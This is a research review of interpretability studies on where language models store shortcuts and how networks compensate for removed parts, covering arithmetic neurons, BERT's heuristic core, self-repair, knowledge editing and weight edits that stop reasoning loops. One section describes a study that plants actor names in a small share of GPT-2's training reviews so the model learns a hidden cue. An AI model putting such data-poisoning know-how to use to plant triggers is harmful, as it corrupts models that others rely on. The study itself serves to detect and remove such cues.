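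This is similar to redundancy, but none of these rules could produce the answer by itself, so removing enough of them destroys the behaviour. In Pythia, switching off 25 neurons per layer that matched a given sum reduced accuracy almost to zero, while switching off the same number of randomly chosen arithmetic neurons reduced it much less.

The errors also fit this account. Nikankin and colleagues expected the model to fail on sums that matched too few neurons, but the sums it got wrong matched more neurons on average than those it got right. The two groups differed slightly in how much those neurons together raised the score of the right answer.

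The neurons seem to develop gradually. The researchers examined Pythia every 10,000 training steps from step 23,000 to step 143,000, and found more of the final neurons as training went on. At each point, the final neurons already present accounted for an average of 79% of the rules' contribution, so the model didn't seem to be replacing an earlier method.

It is debatable whether any of this counts as a shortcut. The experiment includes no misleading cue, and knowing that a result lies between 150 and 180 does make 158 more likely. Llama 3 8B gets 97% of these additions and 84% of the multiplications right. The experiment shows that a model can build a mostly reliable skill from simple rules, and that such a skill has no single component to correct when it fails.

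### Separate rules or separate digits?

In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) found a more orderly structure in the same kind of calculation. They looked for neurons that distinguish one digit sum from another, such as 7 + 1 in the units column, and tested whether those neurons control only their own digit.

In one test, the model was given 347 + 231 = 578 to solve. The researchers replaced the activity of the neurons for the units digit with their activity from 261 + 512 = 773. The model answered 573, so only the last digit changed. In Llama 3 8B, replacements like this produced exactly the expected mixed answer in 51% of additions for the units digit, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. In Llama 3 70B, the rates were only 15% to 33.5%. The main tests excluded sums with a carry, where the digits can't be independent.

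Baeumel and colleagues conclude that models do more than combine heuristics. The heuristic and digit-by-digit accounts are partly compatible, since a neuron for "the tens digit is 6" fits both. A neuron for results between 150 and 180 is harder to explain with a purely digit-by-digit method.

The two studies also give very different numbers of neurons. Baeumel and colleagues counted neurons whose activity reflects a digit sum, and in Llama 3 8B an average of 60.3% of the MLP neurons in a layer belonged to one of the digit groups. Nikankin and colleagues looked for the smallest set of neurons that could preserve the answer, and their figure was 1.5%. A neuron can reflect a sum without being needed for the answer, so any estimate of how widely a network stores a skill depends on the criterion used to count neurons.

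### The same neurons in symbols, words and code

If these neurons responded only to expressions like "226 − 68 =", the model would need other neurons for a word problem with the same numbers. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita tested this in July 2026 in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, using three Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. They wrote each calculation as a symbolic expression, a word problem and Python code, and searched for the important neurons in each format separately.

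The three searches overlapped most when the researchers kept only the 50 to 100 most important neurons per layer. Lower-ranked neurons were more often specific to one format. Switching off the shared neurons quickly degraded performance in all three formats, while switching off the same number of random neurons had little effect.

The format still affected accuracy. Llama 3 8B got 97% of multiplications right in code, 75% in symbols and 65% in word problems. To find out why, Naganna and colleagues took calculations that the model solved in code or words but not in symbols, and copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction and 80% to 85% of those in multiplication. Copying the activity of random neurons corrected almost none.

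Naganna and colleagues infer that the model has one set of arithmetic neurons, which are sometimes in the wrong state. Their test supports a shared set, but it is less informative about why the model failed. The neurons copied from the successful run may already hold the right answer, so copying them could simply supply it. The error may have arisen earlier, for example if attention heads failed to deliver the two numbers properly. The researchers didn't test that possibility.

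The neurons also don't do exactly the same job in every format. On average, only 30.6% of the shared neurons in the 8-billion-parameter model matched exactly the same rules in all three formats. This is a strict test, because a neuron can match several rules and a difference in one of them counts as a mismatch. On a more lenient measure, the overlap between a neuron's rules in two formats averaged 0.75, where 1 means the rules are identical.

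### The heuristic core of BERT

In HANS, word overlap can be a misleading cue. *The Heuristic Core* investigates which parts of BERT rely on this cue and which parts let the model override it.

The BERT in this study got 86.7% of sentence swaps right after five passes through MNLI, while the one McCoy and colleagues tested got 0%. Its accuracy on these pairs began to rise long after its accuracy on MNLI had levelled off. However, longer training may not explain the whole difference, because copies of BERT trained with different random seeds also vary widely on HANS.

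The researchers *pruned* the trained model, removing components while trying to keep its behaviour the same. They left the remaining weights fixed and used an optimisation procedure to choose which attention heads and MLP layers to keep. They replaced each removed component's output with its average over the training data. They ran this procedure with 12 random seeds to remove half of the components, and with 12 more to remove 70%. The procedure could have removed MLP layers but never did.

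With half of their components removed, all 12 versions scored within 3 points of the full model on MNLI, but their results on HANS varied much more. One version got 41.4% of the swaps right and another got 19.5%, but the second did better on sentences like "If the artist slept, the actor ran". With 70% removed, the versions still scored 74% to 76% on MNLI but almost always followed the shortcuts on HANS.

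One explanation was that BERT contains separate subnetworks for the shortcut and for the correct method, and that they compete during training. In that case, the pruned versions that resist the shortcut should have little in common with those that follow it. But nine attention heads appeared in all 24 versions. BERT has 144 heads, so if each of the 12 smaller versions had kept a random 30% of them, the expected number of heads common to all 12 would be

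144 × 0.3¹² ≈ 0.00008

The researchers pruned copies of BERT saved during training. As BERT improved on HANS, the smallest version that could match it there grew larger, while the size needed to match it on MNLI hardly changed. The competing-subnetworks account predicts instead that the model should need fewer components once the correct method wins. The same nine heads were already present before the improvement began. The researchers call them the *heuristic core*, and infer that BERT learned to handle the harder pairs by adding more heads that use the core's output.

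The nine core heads do fairly simple things. Four of them link words that appear in both sentences. Others attend to the previous or next word, or to the marker that separates the sentences.

### Why removing the core makes BERT worse

If the core heads only carried the shortcut, switching them off should make BERT better at the pairs where the shortcut fails. Some of the results were the reverse:

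| Head switched off | MNLI | Subject–object swap | "If" clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3% | 86.7% | 33.0% |
| Average head outside the core | 83.2% | 86.2% | 33.5% |
| Layer 2, head 5 | 83.4% | 70.3% | 28.5% |
| Layer 3, head 7 | 83.5% | 68.6% | 28.2% |
| Layer 4, head 0 | 82.9% | 45.4% | 21.2% |
| The three heads above together | 80.4% | 3.6% | 20.1% |
| Layer 10, head 10 | 81.5% | 84.7% | 41.1% |

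Removing one attention head in layer 4 almost halved BERT's accuracy on swaps. Removing three reduced it to 3.6% but lowered accuracy on MNLI by less than 3 points. A developer who checked only the MNLI score would conclude that these heads hardly matter.

The shortcut and the correct answer are entangled, meaning that they depend on some of the same components. To notice that the doctor and the president have changed places, a model first has to match each word with its counterpart in the other sentence. Those matches alone suggest that the sentences mean the same thing, so the model also needs information about word order to tell that they differ.

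Nothing else in the network made up for the loss of these three heads. If other parts could do the same matching for the correct method, accuracy on swaps would have stayed near 86.7% without the heads. Removing all three together lowered accuracy by 83.1 points, more than the sum of the losses from removing each separately (75.8 points), so the heads may partly compensate for one another.

The same figures don't show whether more than one part of the network carries the shortcut itself. With three core heads removed, BERT's accuracy on swaps was 3.6%, so it still gave the shortcut's answer, "entailment", to more than 96% of them. At least one head that matches repeated words remained, and it may have been enough to produce that answer. BERT may also default to "entailment" when it detects no clear evidence against it, whichever heads remain.

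*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) gives general reasons for caution with results like these. Further damage doesn't show up once accuracy is near its minimum, and researchers need matched controls to tell a specific role from general disruption. The BERT study compares single core heads with single other heads, and removing one of the other heads lowered accuracy on swaps by only half a point on average. It reports no such comparison for removing three heads at once, so the drop to 3.6% is less certain evidence than the drop from removing the layer 4 head alone.

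The researchers repeated the analysis on the task of judging whether two questions mean the same thing. The difficult pairs use the same words with different meanings, such as "How is Perth better than Melbourne?" and "How is Melbourne better than Perth?" The layer 4 head was again the most important. Removing it lowered accuracy on these pairs from 14.8% to 3.3%. Five of the eight core heads for this task are also core heads for MNLI, so BERT may have learned to match words during pretraining.

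A few core heads seem to push the model toward the shortcut. Without head 10 in layer 10, BERT's accuracy on the "if" sentences rose from 33.0% to 41.1%, but its MNLI score fell by 1.8 points. The gain is small, and the model still got most of the "if" sentences wrong.

### Actor names in film reviews

Word matching is useful for understanding sentences, which may be why BERT's correct method came to depend on it. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) studied a cue with no such use. They trained GPT-2 to judge whether film reviews are positive or negative, and planted the names of two arbitrarily chosen actors in the training data. One name appeared only in positive reviews and the other only in negative ones.

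The names appeared in 72 of 24,862 training reviews, or about 0.3%. GPT-2 still learned to rely on them:

| Type of review | Original name | Name linked to positive reviews | Name linked to negative reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 84.1% right | 96.8% right | 54.3% right |
| Negative | 69.9% right | 33.4% right | 87.4% right |

Misleading names lowered accuracy by an average of 33 points. When 1% of the training reviews contained a planted name, the model misclassified every test review with a misleading one. Even when each name appeared in only 0.1% of the training reviews, and one in five of those appearances was in the wrong kind of review, misleading names lowered accuracy by about 4 points. So a cue can become influential after few examples if it is distinctive and almost always right.

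To trace the effect, Eshuijs and colleagues replaced a planted name with a random name of the same length and gender. They used *path patching*, a form of activation patching that also controls which later components receive the changed activation. This shows whether a component affects the answer directly or through other components.

One attention head in the last layer had the largest direct effect, and two in the layer before had smaller ones. The researchers call these *label heads* because each adds information at the end of the prompt that favours one of the two labels. The MLP layers had almost no direct effect, but the first MLP layer had a large indirect effect. It appears to attach information to the actor's name that the label heads then use.

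Eshuijs and colleagues describe this as a decision made before the model has processed the whole review. GPT-2 computes all positions of a text in parallel, but each position receives information only from the words before it. If a review names an actor and then says that the viewer fell asleep, what the model stores at the actor's name can't depend on the later words. If a label head turns this stored information directly into support for "positive", the rest of the review doesn't affect that contribution. Other heads can still add evidence from the later words, so the early contribution doesn't always determine the answer.

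The researchers measured how much of the effect passes through these components. In reviews with a random name, they replaced only the activity along this path with what the name linked to negative reviews would have produced. Accuracy on positive reviews fell from 83.1% to 72.1%. With the linked name itself in the review, accuracy was 63.5%, so the path reproduced a little over half of the effect. On negative reviews, where the name raises accuracy, it reproduced about two thirds.

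When Eshuijs and colleagues switched off the label heads, the loss caused by misleading names fell from about 30 points to 6, with little harm to the rest of the classification. In GPT-2, unlike in BERT, these heads seemed to matter little for anything else in this task.

The effect was also concentrated in fewer components when the planted names appeared more often in training. If this held generally, it would count against the idea that repetition spreads a shortcut across the network. But the result comes from one small model and a cue that the researchers planted.

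### How far the results extend

| | Arithmetic | BERT's heuristic core | Actor names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main model | Llama 3 8B (8 billion parameters) | BERT (0.125 billion) | GPT-2 (about 0.1 billion) |
| Training for the task | None beyond pretraining | Fine-tuning on MNLI | Fine-tuning on reviews with planted names |
| Method | Patching single neurons, then switching them off | Pruning, then switching off heads | Path patching, then switching off heads |
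| Components found | 3,200 MLP neurons per operator | Nine attention heads | Three attention heads and the first MLP layer |
| Effect of removing them | Correct sums fail | Correct answers to swaps fail | Most of the shortcut's effect disappears |

Some of these differences come from the methods. The BERT study treated each MLP layer as one unit and never removed any, so it doesn't show whether particular neurons inside those layers also carry the shortcut. The arithmetic study examined single neurons because patching had already shown that MLP layers did most of the arithmetic. Finding nine heads for word overlap and 3,200 neurons for subtraction therefore doesn't show that word overlap is more localised.

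Model size can't explain why removal worked for actor names but not for word overlap. *The Heuristic Core* also tests a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on MNLI, with mixed results. Removing one core head raised its accuracy on the "if" sentences from 47.4% to 57.6%, while removing another lowered it to 34.5%. Part of the gain may have come from answering "entailment" less often, because removing the first head also lowered accuracy by 3.7 points on a similar type of sentence where "entailment" was right. In GPT-2, how cleanly a shortcut can be removed seems to depend on the cue and the task.

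How the model was pretrained may also matter. In RoBERTa, which has BERT's design but had more pretraining, the researchers found 11 core heads, and removing them did less damage. The largest drop on swaps was from 99.4% to 89.8%. The researchers urge caution in applying the BERT results to models with more than about 7 billion parameters, which may learn to resist shortcuts in a different way.

The experiments also don't cover shortcuts that act through written reasoning, because every model had to answer immediately with a single label or number. The actor names were irrelevant to the task, but a short distance is often a good reason to walk, and a model may use the components behind that shortcut to give good advice about other errands. Every model here with a billion parameters or more was tested only on arithmetic. These studies therefore don't show where a large model's tendency to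 recommend walking to the car wash comes from, or whether removing it would also harm the model's answers about the coffee shop.

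## Does the network make up for a removed part?

Networks can make up for a removed part to some extent, but they don't need a second copy of anything to do so. When an edit fails to remove a shortcut, that therefore doesn't prove the network holds the shortcut in too many places. Most of the evidence concerns facts or next-token prediction, so it applies to shortcuts only by analogy.

### Four properties that are easy to confuse

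Redundancy, compensation and entanglement (the problem with BERT's heuristic core) can each make an edit fail. A behaviour can also be *spread out*, meaning that many components each contribute a little to it, as with arithmetic in Llama 3. None of these components could produce the behaviour alone, unlike a redundant one.

The four properties predict different results when a researcher removes one component. One useful check is to *freeze* the remaining components by holding their outputs at the values they had in the intact network.

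| Property | After removing one component | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Spread out | The behaviour weakens a little | Remove more components and see whether the losses add up |
| Redundant | The behaviour survives | Freeze the other components: it still survives |
| Compensated for | The behaviour weakens less than expected | Freeze the other components: it now weakens by the full amount |
| Entangled | Correct answers suffer too | Test questions that need the correct method |

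A behaviour can have several of these properties at once. For example, suppose six attention heads each add 1 unit to the score of the shortcut's answer, while the right answer gets 3 units.

| Change to the network | Shortcut's answer | Right answer | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 3 | Shortcut |
| Remove two heads | 4 | 3 | Shortcut |
| Remove four heads | 2 | 3 | Right |
| Remove four heads, and later layers restore half the loss | 4 | 3 | Shortcut |
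| Remove four heads, two of which also gave the right answer 1 unit each | 2 | 1 | Shortcut |

Removing two heads lowers the log-odds of the shortcut's answer from 3 to 1, so its probability falls from 95% to 73%. The model still gives that answer, even though nothing compensates for the missing heads.

Removing four heads with compensation gives the same scores as removing two without it. A researcher therefore can't tell from the output which happened, and has to look at what the other components did. If later layers always restore half the loss, removing all six heads produces only a tie.

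None of the six heads is strictly redundant, because one head alone adds only 1 unit, which is too little to outweigh the opposing 3. If each head added 4 units, any one would be enough to keep the shortcut in place after the other five were removed.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model, can compensate for a removed part. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they replaced one layer's output with that layer's output on other prompts.

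They compared two measures of a layer's importance. The *direct effect* is how much the layer's own output adds to the score of the model's top answer. The *total effect* is how much that score falls when they replace the layer's output and let later layers respond. The total effect should be at least as large, because later layers also lose information they would have used, but it was smaller for most prompts and layers.

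In one example from "The Hydra Effect", ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more than before. Some late MLP layers, which lower the top answer's score in the intact model, lowered it less after the ablation. The paper calls this compensation the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off.

These responses were strongest at the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost score. Removing a layer with a direct effect of 1 unit would therefore lower the score by only about 0.3 units. On average, the repair was incomplete for every layer after the 13th of 32.

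This version of Chinchilla was trained without *dropout*, one earlier explanation for why networks can make up for a removed part. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training, which rewards the network for working without them. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that ordinary training may occasionally break components and have a similar effect.

### Single heads in ordinary text

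A whole attention layer is a large thing to remove, and factual prompts are a narrow kind of text. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads from several models while the models read general text. They defined self-repair as the difference between the actual change in the right token's score and the change in the head's direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is

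−0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3

For many heads in later layers, the rest of the network compensated when the head was removed. This self-repair was incomplete on average and varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction. For some heads, the direct effect on the output was almost useless for predicting what removing them would do.

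Part of the repair came from a rescaling step, in which the model brings its final list of numbers to a standard overall size before converting them into scores. Removing a head whose output aligns with the rest of the network's tends to make those numbers smaller overall, so the rescaling amplifies what remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they treat the figure as a rough guide because self-repair is hard to express as a percentage.

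Small groups of neurons also made a large difference to the repair. In Llama-7B, the most helpful neuron in the final MLP layer made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. The neurons that helped differed between prompts. In Pythia-160M, a much smaller model, no neuron was among the ten most helpful for more than 16% of the tokens. Removing one backup neuron as well therefore wouldn't prevent the repair in general.

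These measurements cover only what a head adds directly to the next token's score, so they could miss compensation for a component that works mainly through other components, such as the first MLP layer in the GPT-2 model with the planted actor names.

### Backup heads or weaker opposition?

The term "self-repair" suggests a spare part that switches on when the main part fails. The clearest candidates for such parts are in GPT-2 small, in a task where the model should complete "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three attention heads do much of the copying of that name to the output.

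In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report that removing all three main heads changes the log-odds of the right name over the other, originally 2.57, by only 0.28. Earlier research had identified eight backup heads. Removing these along with the main three does 1.9 times as much damage as expected from their separate effects.

A head that does nothing until the main heads fail looks irrelevant in the intact model. Gong and colleagues therefore measured the effect of removing each candidate head twice:

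backup score = effect after removing the main heads − effect with the main heads present

Ranking heads by this score placed a known backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model. When the heads removed first were a different set of three that did similar damage, the score's figure was 40%, so these backups seem to respond to the loss of particular heads and not to damage in general. After the main three heads were removed, holding the selected heads at their original outputs sharply reduced the model's preference for the right name, which counts as compensation by the test in the table above.

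But a component can compensate without switching on. Rushing and Nanda give the example of a component that adds 1 unit to an answer's score and a later one that responds by subtracting 0.7, for a net effect of 0.3. If we remove the earlier component, the later one stops subtracting, so the score falls by 0.3 instead of 1. The network appears to have repaired the other 0.7, although it has no spare source of the answer.

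Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this explains self-repair in general. They gave four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters statements to judge as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried 53% to 57% of the effect on the verdict. The researchers varied the strength λ of these neurons' signal from 1 (normal) through 0 (no information about the verdict) to −1 (the signal for the opposite verdict), rather than only removing it.

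A backup that switches on should stay flat until the signal becomes weak enough and then rise. A component that always opposes the signal should respond in proportion, giving a straight line:

contribution = own + γλ

Here, "own" is what the component contributes when the signal is absent, and γ measures its response to the signal. Suppose own is 0.5 and γ is −1. In the intact model, the component contributes −0.5, which works against the verdict. With the signal removed, it contributes +0.5. Its contribution has risen by 1, although the way it responds to the signal hasn't changed.

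Of 81 later components tested, 68 responded reliably to the signal, and 52 of those opposed it. Lines fitted to the responses at three signal strengths predicted the responses at two others with a median error of about 9% of each component's range. In GPT-2 small's name task, seven of the ten heads that could be tested followed the same rule, and all seven opposed the signal.

This is good evidence against a sudden switch in these cases, but another smooth curve might fit as well as a straight line. Ahmad and colleagues chose components whose weights linked them to words such as "true" and "false", so 52 out of 68 isn't an estimate of how common opposition is in the whole network. Their main experiments cover only one task and one answer position.

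Under both accounts, a component whose own contribution is positive supports the answer once the main signal is gone, so removing it as well would do further damage. They differ on whether the component was idle before the ablation. In either case, compensation after an ablation doesn't show that the network had stored several complete versions of the behaviour.

### Are changes in earlier layers undone more?

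Networks also cancel some of their own computation when no part has been removed. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, used cosine similarity to compare what different layers add to the list of numbers at each position. This measure is 1 when two contributions point the same way, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite.

In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Qwen2, the similarity between the contributions of neighbouring layers averaged about −0.2. When two contributions are equal in size, a similarity of −0.2 means the later one cancels a fifth of the earlier one. Layers further apart did not cancel each other on average. The cancellation between neighbours appeared during pretraining and was strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers.

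Patrawala and colleagues also changed the strength of one layer's contribution and found that the next layer's correction changed to match. This suggests that the next layer might partly cancel a change made early in the network. But GPT-2 has well-documented backup heads even though it shows no consistent correction between neighbouring layers, so this mechanism can't account for all self-repair.

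*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that early changes fade. The researchers gave six open models long sequences made up of two or three different letters, generated by a process that moves between hidden states. To predict the next letter well, a model has to estimate which state the process is in. The researchers located this estimate in the activations and shifted it towards a different state.

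When the model's prediction was shifted in roughly the first third of the layers, later layers appeared to erase the new prediction and restore the original. Shifts made in layers after that persisted, and those in the final third had the strongest effect on the model's output. The Gemma models did not show the same pattern.

Balcells and colleagues mention self-repair only as a possible explanation. Another is that later layers recalculated the estimate from the letters, which were still in the prompt. A similar problem could arise with the car-wash question, because later layers can still access the short distance in the text. But these experiments changed activations during a single run, and a weight edit might have a different effect.

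### Finding a fact doesn't show where to edit it

Much of the research on weight edits concerns facts. A standard way to locate a fact is *causal tracing*. Researchers add noise to the subject of a prompt, such as "Paris" in "Paris is located in", so that the model can no longer answer. They then restore the activations of a few layers at a time and measure how much the probability of the right answer recovers. The layers that produce the largest recovery seem to carry the fact.

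Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that editing the layers that tracing identifies doesn't help. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and then replaced each with a false one using ROME, an editing method that changes one weight matrix in one MLP layer. At layer 6, which ROME usually edits, the correlation between how strongly tracing pointed to the layer and how well the edit worked was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero.

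The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%. However, ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain apart from the failures at that layer.

Even so, an edit can change an answer at a layer that doesn't seem to hold the fact, so a successful edit doesn't prove that the researcher found where the network stored it. In the toy case, an edit that adds 4 units to the right answer would make it win by 7 to 6 without changing any of the six shortcut heads.

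The result also limits what we can infer from the experiments on early layers, because ROME worked in GPT-J even at layer 1, so later layers don't always undo an early change. Hase and colleagues did find a link between editing success and tracing results when they changed the editing task to match the tracing procedure, by adding noise to the subject and training the model to recover the true answer. But editing the same early-to-middle layer for every fact still worked better than using the tracing results to choose the layer.

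### Edited facts that come back

An edit can work on the test prompt and fail when the context changes. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (Xie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes an edit that changed Llama 3 8B's answer for the US president from Joe Biden to Donald Trump. The edited model completed "The President of the United States is" with Trump's name, but it returned to Biden's when the prompt began by asking whether Joe Biden was the president.

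They tested several editing methods with three kinds of added text. In the results below, every method gave the new answer 100% of the time without that text. With it, the old answer returned at these rates:

| Editing method | Wikipedia summary of the old answer | Old answer repeated | Question containing the old answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 49% | 31% | 29% |
| ROME | 55% | 62% | 38% |
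| MEMIT | 53% | 40% | 37% |
| AlphaEdit | 73% | 68% | 35% |

These rates don't show how often edits fail in ordinary use, because Xie and colleagues selected test cases where an edited model had reverted to the old answer. The added text also contains the old answer, so the model may partly be copying a name it has just read. Xie and colleagues traced the reversals largely to attention heads in later layers that bring information about the old answer to the end of the prompt, which would fit either explanation.

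In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by recovering old facts without mentioning them in the prompt. They made thousands of edits with ROME and MEMIT, such as changing what Marie Curie discovered from radium to krypton. They then trained a *mask*, a fixed pattern that sets some of the edited layer's weights to zero. If each edit had overwritten its fact in a different way, one mask shouldn't be able to reverse them all.

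The masks removed between 4.5% and 15.3% of the edited layer's weights. On edits the researchers hadn't used to train the mask, the model again preferred the original answer to the new one in 68% to 82% of cases, depending on the model and method. Its top answer matched the original model's in 60% to 78% of cases. When the researchers kept the mask in place during editing, ROME's success rate fell from 98% to 38%.

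Holmov and colleagues conclude that these edits suppress the original fact instead of erasing it. In GPT-2 XL, ROME adds an unusually strong signal at the edited layer, and attention heads in later layers give that signal so much weight that the model produces the new answer. The average probability of the answer was 0.045 for the original facts and 0.87 for the edited ones. The mask removed most of this extra influence, while the later MLP layers continued to process the original fact much as before.

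The recovery is convincing evidence that many original facts survived, since a mask can only remove weights and can't add a missing fact for each prompt. It is less clear how general the mechanism is, because the test edits involved the same ten types of relation as the training edits, and the detailed analysis covered only GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.2 3B. The recovery also doesn't show that the network stored spare copies of a fact. It may have had only one, which the edit outweighed but did not remove.

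### No direct test for shortcuts

No published experiment seems to test directly whether a language model stores a shortcut redundantly. The work on the name task in GPT-2 uses the closest method, but the backup heads there support the right answer rather than a shortcut. Edits to facts often leave the old fact intact, but it is a separate question whether small edits to behaviour also leave the old behaviour intact.

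The planted actor names would be a good case for the missing test. With the label heads switched off, misleading names still caused a loss of about 6 points. That loss could come from components that contributed all along or from ones that changed their output after the ablation. Researchers could distinguish these by switching off the same heads while freezing the outputs of all other components. If misleading names still cause a 6-point loss, the rest of the shortcut was already spread across other components. If the loss falls to 2 points, compensation accounts for the other 4.

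To test whether any one component can produce the shortcut alone, researchers would have to switch off all the others that carry the cue, and repeat this for each component. To test whether repetition makes a shortcut redundant, they would also need to train models with different numbers of planted names. If it does, models that saw the names more often should have more components that can each produce the shortcut alone.

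## Have small weight edits removed a default?

Small weight edits have removed some defaults. In November 2026, several research groups stopped a small language model from repeating itself endlessly, in one case by changing only 140 of its 873 million weights. None of these groups tried to remove a shortcut, though, and endless repetition was probably easier to stop than a shortcut would be.

### Stopping endless repetition with 140 weights

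Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model from Alibaba, has a thinking mode in which it writes out its reasoning before answering. Often the reasoning never ends, because the model repeats phrases such as "Wait, let me reconsider" until it runs out of tokens. Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, gave it the 500 problems in MATH500 with a limit of 4,096 tokens each. It finished its reasoning on only one or two of them and scored 15.4%. (Some answers inside unfinished reasoning evidently counted.)

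To find an edit, Syed had the model solve training problems with thinking mode off, kept the correct solutions and rewrote them as examples of reasoning that ends. Syed then computed the gradient for each weight, which measures how strongly training on these examples would change it, and trained only the weights with the largest gradients. As a control, Syed trained the same number of randomly chosen weights.

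| Weights trained | Accuracy, largest gradients | Accuracy, random positions |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39.0% | not tested |
| 1,398 | 42.9% | 16.3% |
| 139,750 | 45.5% | 43.4% |

Training 1,398 randomly chosen weights had almost no effect, so at that size it mattered which weights Syed trained. But with 139,750 weights, still only 0.016% of the model, random positions worked almost as well as the chosen ones. An edit to a tiny share of the model can therefore be large enough to work almost anywhere, in which case its success is weak evidence of where the behaviour comes from.

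### Why the edit acts like a constant

The "bias" in Syed's title means a bias term, not cognitive bias. In many networks, a layer multiplies its inputs by weights and then adds a fixed number, the bias term. The linear layers of Qwen3.5-0.8B have no bias terms, so they have no direct way to add the same amount for every input.

But a weight can do this if its input hardly varies. One of the numbers that the third layer's attention part computes has an average of −2.69 and a standard deviation of only 0.07. If we raise a weight on this input by 0.1, the output changes by

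0.1 × (−2.69) ≈ −0.27

at almost every position, whatever the text is about. More generally, if nearly constant inputs have averages μ₁, μ₂ and so on, and the edit changes their weights by Δ₁, Δ₂ and so on, it adds roughly

b = μ₁Δ₁ + μ₂Δ₂ + …

to the list of numbers at every position. Four such inputs in the first three layers account for 113 of the 140 weights. This makes sense because all the training examples called for the same change, which was to finish sooner.

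Syed tested the explanation by training a new edit confined to those four inputs, then calculating the constants the edit should add in each of the three layers and adding them to the unedited model. On 96 problems, the model with the constants scored 45.8%, the edited model 42.7% and the unedited model 11.5%. The constants matched the edit's accuracy but not its full effect, since the model with the constants finished its reasoning on 57 problems and the edited model on 69.

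The original edits also changed weights outside the four inputs. Syed split the 1,398-weight edit into the part on those inputs and the part elsewhere. With either part alone, the model finished only about 60 to 65 of the 500 problems, compared with about 340 with both. The edit seems to work only above a certain strength. A researcher who had found only one part would have seen most of the repetition remain, and might have concluded that the network stored it too redundantly to remove.

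### Restoring an ability the model already had

With thinking mode off, the unedited model scores 41.0% on MATH500, about the same as the 1,398-weight edit achieves with thinking on. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the largest edit raised accuracy in thinking mode from 13.6% to 56.1%, but the unedited model gets 55.5% without thinking. So the edit mostly restored an ability that the loops had blocked. It did not help with programming, where the edited model finished its reasoning on 36 of 164 problems, down from 61 before the edit.

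Syed also combined this edit with one from a frontier model. Takehi and colleagues at MIT had asked GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, to improve Qwen3.5-0.8B by reading and rewriting its weights without gradients. Astra changed 131,072 weights in two middle layers. As Syed describes it, the change has the form

W′ = W − 6uuᵀW

where W is the set of weights that certain neurons use to write their output and u is a direction of length 1. If those neurons used to add an amount c along u, they now add c − 6c = −5c. They write more along this direction when the model is looping, so Astra's edit depends on the text, while Syed's adds nearly the same thing everywhere.

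With a limit of 32,768 tokens, the two edits have opposite weaknesses:

| Edit | Reasoning finished | Right, if finished | Finished and right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra's edit | 67.8% | 76.8% | 52.1% |
| Syed's edit, 1,398 weights | 87.6% | 52.2% | 45.7% |
| Astra's edit with Syed's largest at half strength | 91.8% | 67.8% | 62.2% |

The last column is the product of the other two. Astra's edit lets the model reason for longer and answer more accurately, but a third of its answers never finish. Adding Syed's edit at half strength fixes most of that. With Syed's edit at full strength, the combination scores only 49.7%, because the model stops too early. The half-strength score of 62.2% is somewhat inflated, since Syed compared three strengths on the test problems, but quarter strength also did well, at 59.8%.

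### One failure and many places to fix it

Other groups fixed the same model by changing different parts of it. In *Exploring Weight-Space Programming*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026) again used Astra as the editor. In *Self-WSP*, Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3.5-0.8B edit itself. The model proposed changes after receiving statistics about its own weights, and a program kept the changes that raised the model's score on practice questions.

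| Source of the edit | Part of the network | Numbers changed | MATH500, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syed | Mostly attention outputs, first three layers | 140 | 15.4% → 39.0% |
| Takehi and colleagues | MLP outputs, two middle layers | 131,072 | 7.9% → 48.1% |
| Hu and colleagues | MLP output, last layer | 1,023 | 8.4% → 37.8% |
| Ling and colleagues | Rate at which the first layer forgets earlier text | 16 | 7.0% → 24.2% |

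The scores can't be compared between rows because the token limits and scoring rules differ. But the first layer, the middle layers and the last layer can't each be the only place where the repetition is stored. As with edits to facts, a successful edit in one place doesn't show that the network stored the behaviour there.

In *Keel*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) studied loops on questions about images, in the same model and a larger one with 2 billion parameters. They told Astra only what the failure looked like and ran it several times independently. When it started from the original weights, it kept returning to the attention outputs of the middle layers. In the smaller model, stronger removal of the directions it found there eliminated more loops, and amplifying those directions added loops. This is good evidence that those outputs contribute to the loops, though edits elsewhere also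 stopped loops.

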